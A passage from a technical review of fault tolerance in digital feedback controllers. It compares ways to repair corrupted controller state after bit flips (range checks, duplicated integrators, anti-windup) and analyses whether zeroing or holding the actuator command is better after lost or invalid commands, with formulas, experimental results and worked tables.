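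The tank is an easy case because its level drifts at a constant rate. For plants with more complicated motion, *On Sampling Time and Invariance* defines a property called M-step hold control invariance. A set of plant states has this property if a controller that changes its command only every M samples can keep the plant within its limits from any state in the set. The basic version guarantees that the plant is within its limits only at the sampling instants, and a robust version also covers the time between them. A designer could look for the largest M at which the set still contains the plant's normal operating states.

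That M may be too high as a hold limit. The controller in the definition computes each command to last M samples, so the command can be cautious. A hold after a bit flip repeats a command that was computed for a single sample, so the designer should also simulate holds that start from the commands the real controller sends, including the largest ones.

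## The case for repairing the controller's state and bounding its output

Zeroing or holding the output can mask an error in the controller's memory but does not correct it. A third option is to repair the memory and tolerate small or brief errors in the output. Its premise is that a wrong command lasting one sample rarely matters, but a wrong number in memory often does. Much of the work on this approach comes from Chalmers and Lund in Sweden and Coimbra in Portugal.

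The doctoral thesis *Low-Cost Fault Tolerance for Continuous Real-Time Control Systems* (2003) argues that a control loop copes with some wrong or late commands in the same way it copes with wind, dust and changes in air temperature. Fault tolerance can therefore aim to keep the whole system from collapsing, which is cheaper than preventing every error in the controller.

Cost matters most in mass production. Gäfvert, Wittenmark and Askerdal (2003), in *On the Effect of Transient Data-Errors in Controller Implementations*, consider a braking computer with ten transient failures per billion hours. One car running continuously would have a failure about every 11,400 years, and 100,000 such cars would have one every 42 days. Aircraft makers handle such rates with redundant hardware, but a car maker would prefer a cheaper processor and a control program that tolerates most of the processor's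 errors.

### Errors that the loop absorbs

A flip in a sensor reading affects the loop in the same way as a one-sample pulse of noise on the sensor. Vinter and colleagues use this equivalence in their 2003 paper to work out which flips need attention. Let G stand for the plant's response to a command and F for the controller's response to a measurement. An error φ_y in the measurement and an error φ_u in the command then change the measured speed by

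−T·φ_y + S·G·φ_u

where S = 1/(1 + G·F) and T = G·F/(1 + G·F). (This T is the loop's response to sensor noise, not the sample time.) In a well-designed loop, S·G is small. T is close to 1 for slow changes and close to 0 for fast ones, and a one-sample pulse is mostly fast change. The effect of either error dies away exponentially, provided that a range check keeps the error small enough for the loop to stay roughly linear.

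An error in the state x lasts much longer than an error in a single command. In the run where x jumped from about 10 degrees to 69, the output took about a second to settle. If the output fell in a straight line, the throttle received roughly 30 degree-seconds too much. The same 59-degree error in a single command would have added 0.9 degree-seconds.

Vinter and colleagues therefore concentrate on variables that the program updates from their own previous values, which in most industrial controllers means the integrator. Many controllers also have a derivative term, proportional to e(k) − e(k−1), but a flip in the stored error disturbs the output for at most two samples, in opposite directions. Constants need separate protection, such as a checksum or protected memory.

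### Wrong, but within a bound

A designer who tolerates errors needs a rule for how large they may be. Prata, Rela and colleagues, in *Robust Assertions and Fail-Bounded Behavior*, call a system fail-bounded if, with high probability, every result is either correct or within a certain distance of the correct value, which is determined by the checks in the program. This model lies between fail-silence and Byzantine failure, in which a faulty computer may output anything.

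They developed it partly through experiments on matrix multiplication. Their program adds a row and a column of sums to each matrix, multiplies the enlarged matrices and tests whether the sums in the result still agree. Without this test, 25.9% of 2,809 injected faults produced a matrix that was wrong by more than the tolerance, compared with 1.8% of 8,645 faults with it. Rounding makes the sums slightly inexact even without a fault, so the program has to accept small discrepancies. Any corruption below the tolerance therefore passes too, and the program can guarantee only that its answer is close.

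The remaining failures came mainly from faults that corrupted data before the program calculated the sums or after it had checked them, and from faults that made the program jump past the check. Floating-point arithmetic adds another problem, because some invalid operations produce a value called "not a number" (NaN), and every ordinary comparison with a NaN is false. A NaN therefore passes a check that rejects only values above the limit, but fails one that accepts only values within the limits.

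How large an error is acceptable in a controller's output depends on the plant. Vinter and colleagues use a failure model in which a control system may produce correct outputs, no outputs, or wrong outputs that have only a minor effect on the plant. *A Study of Failure Models in Feedback Control Systems* (2001) compares this model with fail-silence and arbitrary failure by injecting faults into a controller that balances an inverted pendulum, and evaluates each by the quality of the control.

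### From range checks to a duplicated integrator

The simplest repair uses a range check and one saved copy of the state. Vinter and colleagues tested it in their revised throttle program of 2001. The throttle never stuck at a limit in 2,372 runs with a bit flip, whereas it had stuck in 11 of the 9,290 runs without the checks. Severe failures fell from 0.54% to 0.17% of runs. Wrong outputs overall were no rarer (5.0% before and 5.2% after), because restoring an old copy leaves a small error. The four remaining severe failures were all temporary. A range check can miss such errors when the corrupted state x is still a plausible angle, such as 69.

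A limit on the rate of change catches many of these. Skarin and Karlsson put one on the integrator of their electronic brake, along with a test for infinity and NaN, and restored an earlier value when either check failed. They also compared the stack pointer with a copy after each function call. They flipped every bit of live data, one at a time, in three chosen cycles of the control loop. Critical failures fell from 1.2% of about 88,000 errors to 0.04% (39) of about 93,000.

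Of those 39 failures, 36 came from flips in the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. The repair dealt with nearly everything except errors that send the program to the wrong place, which are also the most likely to skip a check. Even simple recovery code can be wrong. A model checker, which searches a design's possible behaviours for violations, found a case in an early version where the integrator did not return to a correct value. Skarin and Karlsson warn that small changes to a program may change the coverage significantly.

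The robust integrator that Vinter and colleagues published in 2003 detects errors by duplication, so it does not need to judge whether a value is plausible. It keeps two separately updated copies of the state, x₁ and x₂, and a recovery buffer with two places, x₃ and x₄. In every sample the program does the following:

1. It reads the wanted and measured speeds.
2. It compares x₁ with x₂. If they are equal it uses x₁, and if not it uses x₄.
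3. It calculates the throttle command from that value and sends it.
4. It calculates the integrator's input and checks its range, once for each copy. An input outside the range becomes zero.
5. It adds the input, multiplied by the sample time, to x₁ and x₂. Each copy starts from its own old value, unless they disagreed, in which case both start from x₄.
6. It moves x₃ into x₄ and the new x₁ into x₃.

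The controller sends the command before the update, so most of the extra work does not delay the actuator. The range in step 4 comes from the hardware. With a speed sensor that reads from 0 to 10,000 rpm and this controller's gain, the input cannot exceed 76 degrees per second in either direction. The sample time is 12 milliseconds, so even a flip that reverses the sign of the largest valid input shifts x by only 1.82 degrees.

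Suppose x should be 40.0 in this sample and is rising by 0.6 per sample, and a bit flip changes one of its copies to 8. The outcome depends on which copy the flip hits and whether the comparison has already happened.

| Where the flip lands | Value used now (correct: 40.0) | Value used in the next sample (correct: 40.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, before the comparison | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| x₁, after the comparison | 8 | 40.0 |
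| x₂, before the comparison | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| x₂, after the comparison | 40.0 | 40.0 |

In all four cases the integrator ends up 0.6 degrees behind, and feedback makes up the difference. The controller sends one wrong command, in the case where x₁ changes after the comparison. That case is also why the buffer needs a second place. By the next sample the program has calculated a new x₁ from the 8 and copied it into x₃, but x₄ still holds a value from before the flip. To survive n corrupted samples in a row, the buffer needs n + 1 places.

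A hold repeats the whole old command, while the robust integrator adds a slightly old x to a proportional part computed from the current speed error. With the robust integrator, the throttle therefore still responds if the driver asks for more speed in the sample where the flip occurs.

Vinter and colleagues considered keeping three copies and taking a majority vote, which in theory restores the exact value. They objected that if the voted value changes after the vote, the program calculates all three new copies from it, so the copies agree on a wrong number and the next vote can't detect the error. Two copies and a buffer also take less memory and time. The objection applies only to designs with one shared vote. A designer could vote separately for each copy so that a flip in one result corrupts only one copy, but this requires even more code.

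### What the engine experiment found

The experiment again used the Thor processor and a simulated engine. In each run, Vinter and colleagues flipped one random bit in the data cache or registers and followed the loop for 125 samples, or 1.5 seconds.

| Outcome | Ordinary integrator (5,063 runs) | Robust integrator (4,183 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct output | 3,731 (73.7%) | 3,039 (72.7%) |
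| Processor detected an error | 1,144 (22.6%) | 964 (23.0%) |
| Wrong output, at a limit for two samples or more | 15 (0.3%) | 0 |
| Other wrong output | 173 (3.4%) | 180 (4.3%) |

Most of the 15 failures left the throttle fully open until the end of the run. If the robust integrator had failed at the same rate, about 12 of its runs would have ended that way, so a count of zero is very unlikely to be luck. With no failures in 4,183 runs, though, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,400 flips.

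Wrong outputs of all kinds rose from 3.7% to 4.3%. Vinter and colleagues expected the repair to cause some wrong outputs, because the value it restores is one sample old and the resulting command differs slightly from the correct one. But the errors became smaller. Among the runs that did not stay at a limit, the largest deviation in engine speed fell from 1,152 rpm to 369 rpm. The robust version needed 20% more code and 20% more time, which looks low partly because the controller already contained a lot of code for handling the throttle's limits.

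The 1,152 rpm also shows how generous the bound was. Vinter and colleagues counted a run as fail-bounded if the output was at 0 or 70 degrees for no more than one sample, so an ordinary integrator could send the engine more than 1,000 rpm off course and still pass. The stricter 2001 standard counted a throttle error of more than 0.1 degrees for more than one sample as a severe failure, unless the throttle was quickly converging.

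The runs lasted 1.5 seconds, too short to show whether a stuck throttle would have come free later or whether a dormant error would have caused trouble after a minute. The design also assumes that one sample of full throttle is harmless. That is reasonable for an engine with a 12-millisecond sample, since the throttle and engine smooth out brief changes, but not for a plant that reacts within one sample. As in the 2001 experiment, a run stopped when the processor detected an error. This happened in 964 robust runs, more than five times the number of wrong outputs.

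### Flags, constants and a whole jet engine

A throttle controller with one integrator is a favourable test. In *Experimental Dependability Evaluation of a Fail-Bounded Jet Engine Control System*, Vinter, Hannius and colleagues (2005) examined a prototype controller for a jet engine with an afterburner. The controller commands two fuel flows, two sets of guide vanes and the exhaust nozzle. They injected 5,275 bit flips into registers and memory just before the program read the affected data. They set their bound on the engine itself, counting a run as a critical failure if any of the main engine values differed by 20% or more from a fault-free run.

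The flip had no effect in 69.4% of the runs and a bounded effect in 7.0%. The processor's own checks caught 20.1%, the program's checks caught 1.9%, and 1.6% (81 runs) ended in a critical failure. The critical failure rate is probably too low for registers, because a flaw in the debugging tool kept the experimenters from reaching the upper half of each floating-point register, where flips do the most damage.

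Most of the critical failures did not come from accumulated numbers. The engine lost its afterburner in 42 runs, at least 35 of them because a single flag (a true-or-false variable) made the software reinitialise. Another 12 failures came from a constant used to convert true-or-false values into numbers, which stayed wrong and corrupted every later conversion. NaNs reached the control outputs in eight runs, three of which would probably have been critical for flight. Duplicating an integrator protects neither a flag nor a constant, and a range check can't detect a corrupted flag because both of its values are valid.

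Severe failures were also a small minority in another prototype. In *Impact of Soft Errors in a Jet Engine Controller*, Hannius and Karlsson injected more than 7,000 faults into the registers of a different processor, and 23% of them affected the program's outputs. Of the faults that affected outputs, the system detected 91%, while 7% caused harmless changes in thrust and 2% caused severe or potentially catastrophic ones.

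Rolling back by one sample can do more harm in a finite-state machine than in an integrator, which loses only a fraction of a degree. The packaging machine that opens its glue nozzle for a single sample would return to "open" and apply a second dose. It might also miss a signal that lasted only one sample. For outputs like the nozzle's, the designer has to save, along with the state, a record that the action has happened, or make the action harmless to repeat.

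### Anti-windup as a repair

Many controllers already include an anti-windup method that can repair a state without a second copy. Windup occurs when an integrator keeps growing while the actuator is at its limit, and anti-windup is any method of preventing this. The throttle program prevents windup by switching off integration, which does not repair x. If a flip set x to 1,000, x would take more than 12 seconds to fall back to 70, even with integration running at its largest valid input, 76 degrees per second.

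Gäfvert and colleagues use another kind, which feeds the excess back into the state. For the throttle controller it would read

v(k) = Kₚ·e(k) + x(k)

u(k) = v(k), cut off at the limits

x(k+1) = x(k) + T·Kᵢ·e(k) + K·(u(k) − v(k))

where T is again the sample time and K is a gain that the designer chooses. With K = 1, the old state cancels out:

x(k+1) = u(k) − (Kₚ − T·Kᵢ)·e(k)

The new state depends only on the command that went out and the current speed error. If x is 1,000 and the engine is on target, the throttle receives 70 degrees and x is back at 70 one sample later. The controller can also use the formula to resume after a hold without a jump, by setting u(k) to the command that the actuator has been holding and calculating an x that matches it.

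To make the method catch more errors, Gäfvert and colleagues add an artificial limit that is tighter than the actuator's. Let M be the largest target value the controller will ever receive, and let h(j) be the command's response j samples after a unit pulse in the target, with the loop closed. In normal operation the command then satisfies

|u(k)| ≤ M·(|h(0)| + |h(1)| + |h(2)| + …)

For a simulated position servo, a motor that moves to a requested position, the limit was 1.88. An earlier method that ignored the feedback through the plant would have given 341, far too loose to be useful. In one test, an error of 5 was added to an integrator state that normally stays between −1 and 1. Without the limit, the state recovered slowly and the servo strayed far from its target. With the limit and the fastest anti-windup, the state recovered within a few samples. Beyond a certain size, larger flips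 no longer caused larger errors.

If the flip hits the command instead of the state, the method treats the wrong command as a limit being reached and "corrects" a healthy state, so the position error is larger than with no protection. A slower anti-windup is mostly unaffected by such brief errors, but it takes longer to repair a corrupted state. Measurement noise can also push the command past the limit and trigger a needless correction, so the designer has to widen the limit to allow for it. The method does not detect an error that keeps the command below the limit, though the resulting command is no larger than those in normal operation. Duplication detects these smaller errors too, but it needs extra memory and time.

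### Finding the variables that matter

Vinter and colleagues could identify the integrator by reading the program. This is harder in a larger controller, as the jet-engine flags showed. *A Formal Verification Approach to Safeguard Controller Variables from Single Event Upset* (Ganesha and Chakrabarti, 2025) proposes a method for finding the variables to keep in specially hardened registers.

Program slicing, an established technique, first removes every statement that cannot influence the output. The tool then builds a test program containing two copies of the controller. In one copy, a single arbitrary bit of the chosen variable may flip before any use. A model checker searches for an input that makes one copy meet a safety condition and the other violate it. If it finds one, the variable needs protection. The condition can allow for brief errors. In one example, an output is unsafe only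 if it stays out of range for five samples in a row, which is a fail-bounded requirement in logical form.

Their first test program shows why slicing alone selects too many variables. The output starts at 4, and the program runs a loop seven times. If an input x is 10 or less, the program adds 1 to the output each time and ends at 11, which violates the limit of 10. Otherwise a second variable, y, selects an output of 1 or 2, both safe. Slicing selects y because the output depends on it, but no flip in y can cause a violation.

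Slicing kept four variables in each of three small programs, and the model checker cleared one, two and one of them, respectively. The programs had 30 to 45 lines, and only one had the loop structure of a controller. Their safety conditions were simple limits, such as a temperature of at most 30, and the tests did not simulate a plant. The model checker follows a loop only up to a fixed number of rounds, but an integrator error may take many samples to become dangerous. The method is a promising way to find flags and constants that people overlook, but a controller the size of the jet engine's would be a much harder test.

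### Calculating a substitute command

If the controller cannot produce a valid result for several samples, the actuator could follow commands calculated from a model of the plant. At every valid sample, the controller can use the model to calculate the next few commands as well as the current one, and send them all to a buffer near the actuator. When a result is invalid, the actuator takes the next command from the buffer. Alternatively, a compensator can run the model during the outage and calculate each command from the predicted state.

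A small example shows what this can gain. Let p be a plant's deviation from its target, and suppose that it grows by 10% per sample if left alone:

p(k+1) = 1.1·p(k) + u(k)

The controller sends u(k) = −0.6·p(k), which halves the deviation in every sample. The deviation starts at 10, so the controller sends −6, and then it produces no valid result for three samples. The table gives the deviation at the end of the outage, first with no disturbance and then with one that adds 2 in each of the three samples.

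| What the actuator receives | No disturbance | Disturbance of 2 per sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| The last command, −6 | −13.2 | −6.6 |
| Predicted commands: −3, −1.5, −0.75 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

The predicted commands are clearly best when the model is right, because they shrink as the plant approaches its target. With the disturbance, holding does slightly better, but only because the excessive old command happens to push against the disturbance. A disturbance in the other direction would have made holding much worse. The buffer cannot react to anything that happens after the controller fills it, so its advantage shrinks as the outage gets longer or the model gets worse.

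A bit flip may also corrupt the computer that does the predicting. A buffer in the actuator's electronics survives a controller restart, but it only helps if the controller calculated the plan from a healthy state. If a flip in x goes unnoticed for one sample, the whole plan is wrong. The buffer also adds memory that particles can hit, so its commands need a checksum or a second copy. For a single corrupted integrator, the rollback in the robust integrator is simpler and uses current measurements. Predicted commands make more sense for a restart that lasts many samples, where the alternative may be a simpler backup controller.

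Prediction can also help decide whether to intervene. *On the Use of Disaster Prediction for Failure-Tolerance in Feedback Control Systems* (2002) proposes a component called an oracle that calculates how the plant will behave under the failed controller. It triggers recovery only when the control algorithm will no longer be able to compensate, so a harmless flip causes no rollback or needless stop. The test again used an inverted pendulum with faults in its controller computer. The oracle needs an accurate model and must finish its calculation while recovery is still possible, which leaves little time when a pendulum is already falling.

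## Zero against hold when faults are random

Research on control over networks offers the most direct comparison of zeroing and holding. The controller sends its commands by radio or over a shared cable, and some never arrive. Much as after a detected bit flip, the actuator then has no valid command for the current sample, but it still has the previous one and will probably receive a good one soon. Some researchers treat network losses and computer faults as one problem. *Robust performance for switched systems with constrained switching* (2024) considers zero and hold both for lost packets and for control tasks that finish too late on a shared computer. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) assumes that the last command stays in force when a control task misses its deadline.

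Kim and Shin (1994), in *On the Maximum Feedback Delay in a Linear/Nonlinear Control System*, give the clearest account of how upsets relate to lost commands. Lightning or a strong radio field can disturb a controller computer without damaging any component. The computer then either fails to update the command until it has recovered or sends wrong commands. If it detects the fault at once and needs n samples to recover, the circuits that drive the actuator hold the old command during that time. The effect on the plant is the same as when a communication link loses n commands in a row and the actuator holds.

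### Schenato's model

The earlier finding that neither rule always wins comes from a model that Schenato, in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, worked out more fully in 2009. The plant moves according to

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

Here x(k) is the state of the plant, not the controller's memory as in the throttle program. It is a list of numbers, such as a position and a speed, that give the plant's deviation from its target at sample k. The matrix A describes how the deviation develops without a command, and B describes how the command u(k) changes it. In every sample the controller measures x(k) and computes the command L·x(k), where L is a fixed gain. The link loses each command with probability ν, independently of all other losses. With zeroing, the actuator applies

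u(k) = L·x(k) if the command arrives

u(k) = 0 if it does not

With holding, the second line becomes u(k) = u(k−1).

Schenato scores each rule by a quadratic cost:

J = E[ Σ ( x(k)ᵀ·W·x(k) + u(k)ᵀ·U·u(k) ) ]

The sum runs over all samples from the start, and E is the average over all possible patterns of losses. The designer chooses the weights W and U. For a plant whose state is a single number, each term in the sum is W·x² + U·u². A large W penalises deviations from the target, and a large U strong commands. The u term counts only commands that the actuator applies, including repeated ones. J is therefore the average total penalty for bringing the plant back to its target from a given starting deviation.

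Schenato finds the gain L that minimises J for each rule, then compares the rules at their best gains. Holding is harder to analyse because the system's next state depends on the stored command as well as on the plant. In *Networked Control Systems*, Hespanha and Mesquita use zeroing as their basic model and note that this model can also cover holding if the state includes extra variables such as the stored command.

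### When strong commands cost nothing

The simplest case is a plant with one state variable, B = 1, W = 1, U = 0 and a starting deviation of 1. Without control, the deviation changes by a factor of a in every sample, so with a = 1.2 it grows by 20% per sample.

| Rule | Best gain L | Cost J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | −a | 1/(1 − νa²) |
| Hold | −(1−ν)a/(1+νa) | (1 − ν²a²)/(1 − νa²)² |

The zeroing result is easy to check by hand. With L = −a, any command that arrives cancels the deviation, because a·x − a·x = 0. The starting deviation adds 1 to the total. The link loses the first command with probability ν, in which case the deviation becomes a and adds a². It loses the first two with probability ν², and the deviation then adds a⁴ more. The expected total is therefore 1 + νa² + ν²a⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − νa²).

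This aggressive gain works badly with holding. Suppose that x is 1 and the command −1.2 brings it to 0. If the link loses the next command, the actuator repeats −1.2 and drives x to −1.2, while zeroing would have left it at 0. Schenato attributes the overshoot to two or more losses in a row, but with this gain a single loss is enough. The best gain for holding is therefore smaller in magnitude. At ν = 0.1 it is −0.96, which leaves x at 0.24 after the first command but limits the overshoot to −0.68 if the second is lost.

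For a = 1.2, the formulas give these values:

| Loss probability ν | Cost with zero | Best gain with hold | Cost with hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | −1.17 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.17 | −0.96 | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | −0.62 | 2.70 |
| 0.5 | 3.57 | −0.38 | 8.16 |
| 0.6 | 7.35 | −0.28 | 26.0 |

In one of Schenato's simulated runs at ν = 0.5, the link loses the first command and the deviation grows to 1.2. With zeroing, the next command to arrive brings the plant to 0. With holding, the gain is −0.375 and the same command only reduces the deviation to 0.99. In the Schenato conference paper, the formulas at this loss rate also agreed with the average of 10,000 simulated runs.

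Both rules stabilise the plant only if ν is below 1/a², or 0.694 for a = 1.2. Each sample without a new command multiplies the squared deviation by a², and this happens with probability ν, so at νa² = 1 the expected squared deviation does not shrink even if every delivered command brings the deviation to zero. The conference version of Schenato's paper gave a looser condition for holding, ν below 1/a (0.83 here), but this is not sufficient. Above 1/a², the cost formula gives negative values for some combinations of deviation and stored command, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

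### When strong commands are expensive

Few real actuators can give unlimited commands for free, and with U above zero the result can reverse. For W = 1, the lowest cost with zeroing, s, satisfies

s = 1 + a²s − (1−ν)·a²s²/(s + U)

The part 1 + a²s is the cost if the current command does not arrive, and the last term is the average saving from commands that do. After some algebra, Schenato's equations for holding reduce to a similar one for its lowest cost, v:

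v = 1 + a²v − (1−ν)²·a²v²/((1−νa)²·U + (1−ν²a²)·v)

With a = 1.2 and U = 10, these equations give the following costs. (The explicit formula that Schenato prints for holding in this case appears to leave out the cost of the repeated commands, so the values come from the full equations.)

| Loss probability ν | Cost with zero | Cost with hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.86 | 6.86 |
| 0.1 | 7.81 | 7.42 |
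| 0.3 | 11.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 0.6 | 41.5 | 45.6 |

Holding performs better than zeroing until ν reaches about 0.58. A controller that must limit its effort brings the plant back gradually, with small commands that change little from one sample to the next, so the old command is a good substitute for the missing one.

Near the critical rate of 0.694, zeroing is again better than holding, whatever the value of U, because long runs of losses become common. With the gain that is best without losses, −0.49, one command that arrives brings the deviation to 0.71, and it would keep shrinking if no commands were lost. If the link loses the next five commands, the deviation grows to 0.85, 1.03, 1.23, 1.48 and 1.77 with zeroing, and goes to 0.37, −0.05, −0.55, −1.14 and −1.86 with holding. Holding brings the deviation almost to zero after two lost commands, but the same command then drives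 the plant away on the other side. Five losses in a row have a probability of about 8% at ν = 0.6 and of 1 in 100,000 at ν = 0.1. As ν approaches the critical rate, the cost of zeroing grows like 1/(1 − νa²) and the cost of holding like the square of that.

### One lost command

Upsets are so rare that losses hardly ever come close together, so the equations reduce to a simple rule for a single isolated loss. Without losses, the best controller multiplies the deviation by a fixed factor c = a + L in every sample, so each command is c times the one before. If the last command was u, the missing one should have been c·u. Zeroing is wrong by c·u and holding by (1 − c)·u. The extra cost of one wrong command is proportional to the square of its error, so holding is better when c is above one half and zeroing is better when it is below.

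With U = 0, the controller cancels the deviation at once, so c is 0 and zeroing is exactly right. With U = 10, c is 0.71 and holding is better. The two are equally good at U of about 1.8. They are also exactly equal for the example plant in the discussion of predicted commands, where the controller halves the deviation in each sample. If only the second command is lost, the deviation should fall from 5 to 2.5. Zeroing makes it 5.5 and holding makes it −0.5, so both are off by 3.

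A typical fast-sampled loop takes half a second to remove about two-thirds of a deviation and gets a new command every 15.4 milliseconds. Its c is 0.97, so holding gets one missing command wrong by 3% and zeroing gets it wrong by 97%. Under a quadratic cost, the penalties for these errors differ by a factor of about a thousand.

The model also gives zeroing an advantage, because a zero command in it means no deviation from the operating point, not a closed throttle. With fast sampling, holding is therefore the better choice for a single missing command, provided the repeated command was correct.

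### Why average cost cannot decide the matter

The factor of a thousand applies once an upset has happened. Averaged over all the time when nothing happens, the difference between the rules disappears. With U = 0, the gap between the two costs is

(1−ν)·νa²/(1 − νa²)²

which is about νa² when ν is small. Almost all of it comes from a single event: the link loses the command straight after the first large one, and the actuator repeats that large command.

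If a controller with a sample time of 15.4 milliseconds suffers one detected upset every hour, far more than any rate reported for real hardware, ν is about 4 in a million. The gap between zeroing and holding is then 0.000006 on a cost of about 1. With U = 10, holding is better by about 3.5ν, or 2 parts in a million of the total. At ten failures per billion hours, the rate that Gäfvert and colleagues considered for a braking computer, ν would be about 4 in 100 trillion. Gains this small are no reason to choose one output policy over the other, and they would be practically impossible to measure on a real plant.

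Schenato's two rules differ noticeably only at loss rates of 10% or more, which occur on poor radio links. Those rates are irrelevant to upsets, and so is the critical loss probability. An upset matters only if that single event takes the plant somewhere dangerous. In Kim and Shin's stationary model, failures arrive at random for as long as the system runs, and the test is whether the loop stays stable. In their one-shot model, there is a single long failure, and the test is whether the plant leaves its set of allowed states. A designer worried about bit flips mainly needs the one-shot test.

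### Where an upset differs from a lost command

Unlike a lost command, which the receiver notices because nothing arrives, a corrupted command arrives on time and looks like any other. Kim and Shin account for this in their model with a probability d that the computer detects a failure. If it does not, the actuator receives the correct command multiplied by 1 + Δ, where Δ is random, until the fault disappears or the computer detects it. They warn that a period of wrong commands may do more harm than missed updates. In the throttle experiment, 19% of the failures went undetected, so d would be 0.81.

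Late detection can also make the controller hold the wrong command. Kim and Shin describe a failure that goes unnoticed for n₁ samples and then needs n₂ samples of recovery. In their formula, the n₁ wrong commands carry the error Δ, but the command held during recovery is correct. A real output register keeps whatever the controller sent last, so unless the controller stores a command from before the flip, it will hold the corrupted one for n₂ samples. If the flip caused a full-throttle command, the throttle stays fully open during recovery. Zeroing does not depend on the previous command, so late detection weakens the case for holding more than the case for zeroing.

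The controller in Schenato's model also differs from the throttle controller in having no memory. It computes every command from a fresh measurement of the whole plant, so the first command after a loss is always right. After a flip in the throttle controller's integrator, the next command starts from a wrong number, whether the actuator received zero or the old angle in the meantime. Kim and Shin assume that the commands after a recovery are always correct, but for a controller with an integrator that is true only if the recovery repairs the state.

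Some controllers also keep a running estimate of the plant's state, based partly on the commands they have sent. This estimate goes wrong if the actuator has been receiving something else. Hespanha and Mesquita explain that estimation and control become much harder when the controller does not know which commands got through, and they recommend placing the controller next to the actuator if confirmations are unreliable. When the fault is a bit flip, the two are usually close together already, but the program still has to update the estimate with the zeroed or held value, not its own rejected result.

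Finally, one upset can cause the loss of many samples in a row. A half-second restart, for example, loses 33. A run that long would practically never occur in a model that treats each sample's loss as independent and sets its probability from the upset rate. Kim and Shin instead give each possible outage length its own probability, and they ignore the chance that a second failure follows within a few samples. This simplification is sensible for particles that arrive independently, but not for a lightning storm or a faulty power supply.

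### Later comparisons

Several later studies of lossy links drop the assumption that losses are independent. Li, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses*, say holding is much better than zeroing "in most cases especially in the transition phase", when the plant is still moving toward the target. Schenato had mentioned the same intuition but then found exceptions in his calculations.

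Li and colleagues do not compare the rules side by side. Their one worked example uses only holding, on a link where a lost command is followed by another loss with probability 0.9. Outages on this link last ten samples on average, and it loses three commands in four. The plant would keep its deviation if it received no command, but a held command shifts it by the same amount in every sample, so a long outage can carry it far past its target. Their judgement is plausible for short outages in fast-sampled loops, where c is close to 1, but the paper does not establish it. They also mention an improved form of holding by other researchers that discards a held command once it is too old, much like the age limit N.

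Gao, Wu and Fu (2015), in *Two Schemes of Data Dropout Compensation for LQG Control*, included noise and lost sensor readings in their analysis and again concluded that neither rule is superior. Their result is weak support for that conclusion because their equation for holding is the one Schenato derived for zeroing. The stability limits they report for the two rules, 0.306 and 0.69, are the same limit, expressed once as the fraction of commands that arrive and once as the fraction that do not.

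In the simulations of *Stabilization of infinite-dimensional systems under quantization and packet loss* (2024), the link also rounded every number it carried, more coarsely after a loss. Both zeroing and holding brought the plant to rest. Holding produced larger rounding errors after a loss, because it needed the rounding scale to grow faster for stability (a rate of 2.15, against 1.46 with zeroing).

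*Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (Zacchia Lun, Smarra and D'Innocenzo, 2025) is the most informative of these studies. It treats zeroing and holding as the two ends of a scale. When a command does not arrive, the actuator applies φ times the command it last applied, so φ = 0 is zeroing, φ = 1 is holding, and any value in between is a hold that decays toward zero.

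In the simulation, a motor balances a pendulum upright, receiving 12 commands a second over a radio link disturbed by Wi-Fi. The link loses about 9% of commands overall, but about 26% of those sent right after a loss. The pendulum is a demanding plant because, by the model's numbers, its tilt roughly doubles every sample without control.

| Factor φ | Long-run average cost |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (zero) | 0.000505 |
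| 0.3 | 0.000562 |
| 0.5 | 0.000710 |
| 0.7 | 0.001195 |
| 0.9 | 0.005389 |
| 1 (hold) | 0.519529 |

The control cost here is about a thousand times higher with holding than with zeroing. The sampling is slow for such an unstable plant, so the last command predicts the next one poorly, and in a long burst of faults it keeps pushing the plant the wrong way.

Fading the held command settles the loop faster than zeroing after a long burst, though. Zacchia Lun and colleagues also calculate a number that must be below 1 for the average squared deviation to die out, and the lower it is, the faster the loop settles. It is 0.984 for zeroing, 0.993 for holding and 0.980 for φ = 0.921, which fades a held command to half its size in about 0.7 seconds. However, the average cost with that factor is about 15 times that of zeroing, so the designer has to choose between everyday accuracy and resilience to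 rare long outages. An output register could apply the same rule after an upset with one multiplication per sample, but a factor tuned for this pendulum and link can't be expected to suit a throttle.

Zacchia Lun and colleagues also show that a controller designed as if the link lost the same 9% of commands independently is unstable on the real, bursty link. Yet it had the lowest average cost of the three controllers they compared over the 99.95% of simulated one-minute runs without the longest burst, 16 lost commands in a row. Its weakness appeared only when they included the other 0.05%. In the simulation with φ = 0.921, which had a million runs, this raised its average cost from 0.00016 to 0.11, almost 700-fold. They had picked this set of loss patterns because it contained a 16-command burst, and they put the chance of such a burst at less than one in two million.

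An average that depends so heavily on a few extreme runs is a poor basis for choosing what to send an actuator after a bit flip. Work on missed deadlines, including *Robust performance for switched systems with constrained switching* and *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, instead limits how many samples may go without a valid command, which allows guarantees about the worst permitted run.

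## Zero against hold when several samples in a row are lost

During an outage the plant moves without feedback. Its path depends on the output policy, the last command that arrived and the length of the outage. The plant in Schenato's example is simple enough to follow by hand:

x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k)

Without a command, the deviation x grows by 20% per sample. Suppose x starts at 1, the controller sends one valid command, u(0) = L·x(0), and no more commands arrive. The table shows x for two gains L from the earlier calculations. The gain −1.2 is best for zeroing when strong commands are not penalized, and −0.375 is best for holding on a link that loses half its commands.

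| Commands lost so far | Gain −1.2, zero | Gain −1.2, hold | Gain −0.375, zero | Gain −0.375, hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.20 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.64 | 1.19 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | −4.37 | 1.43 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0 | −8.93 | 2.05 | −0.74 |
| 11 | 0 | −38.6 | 6.13 | −5.93 |
| 12 | 0 | −47.5 | 7.36 | −7.49 |

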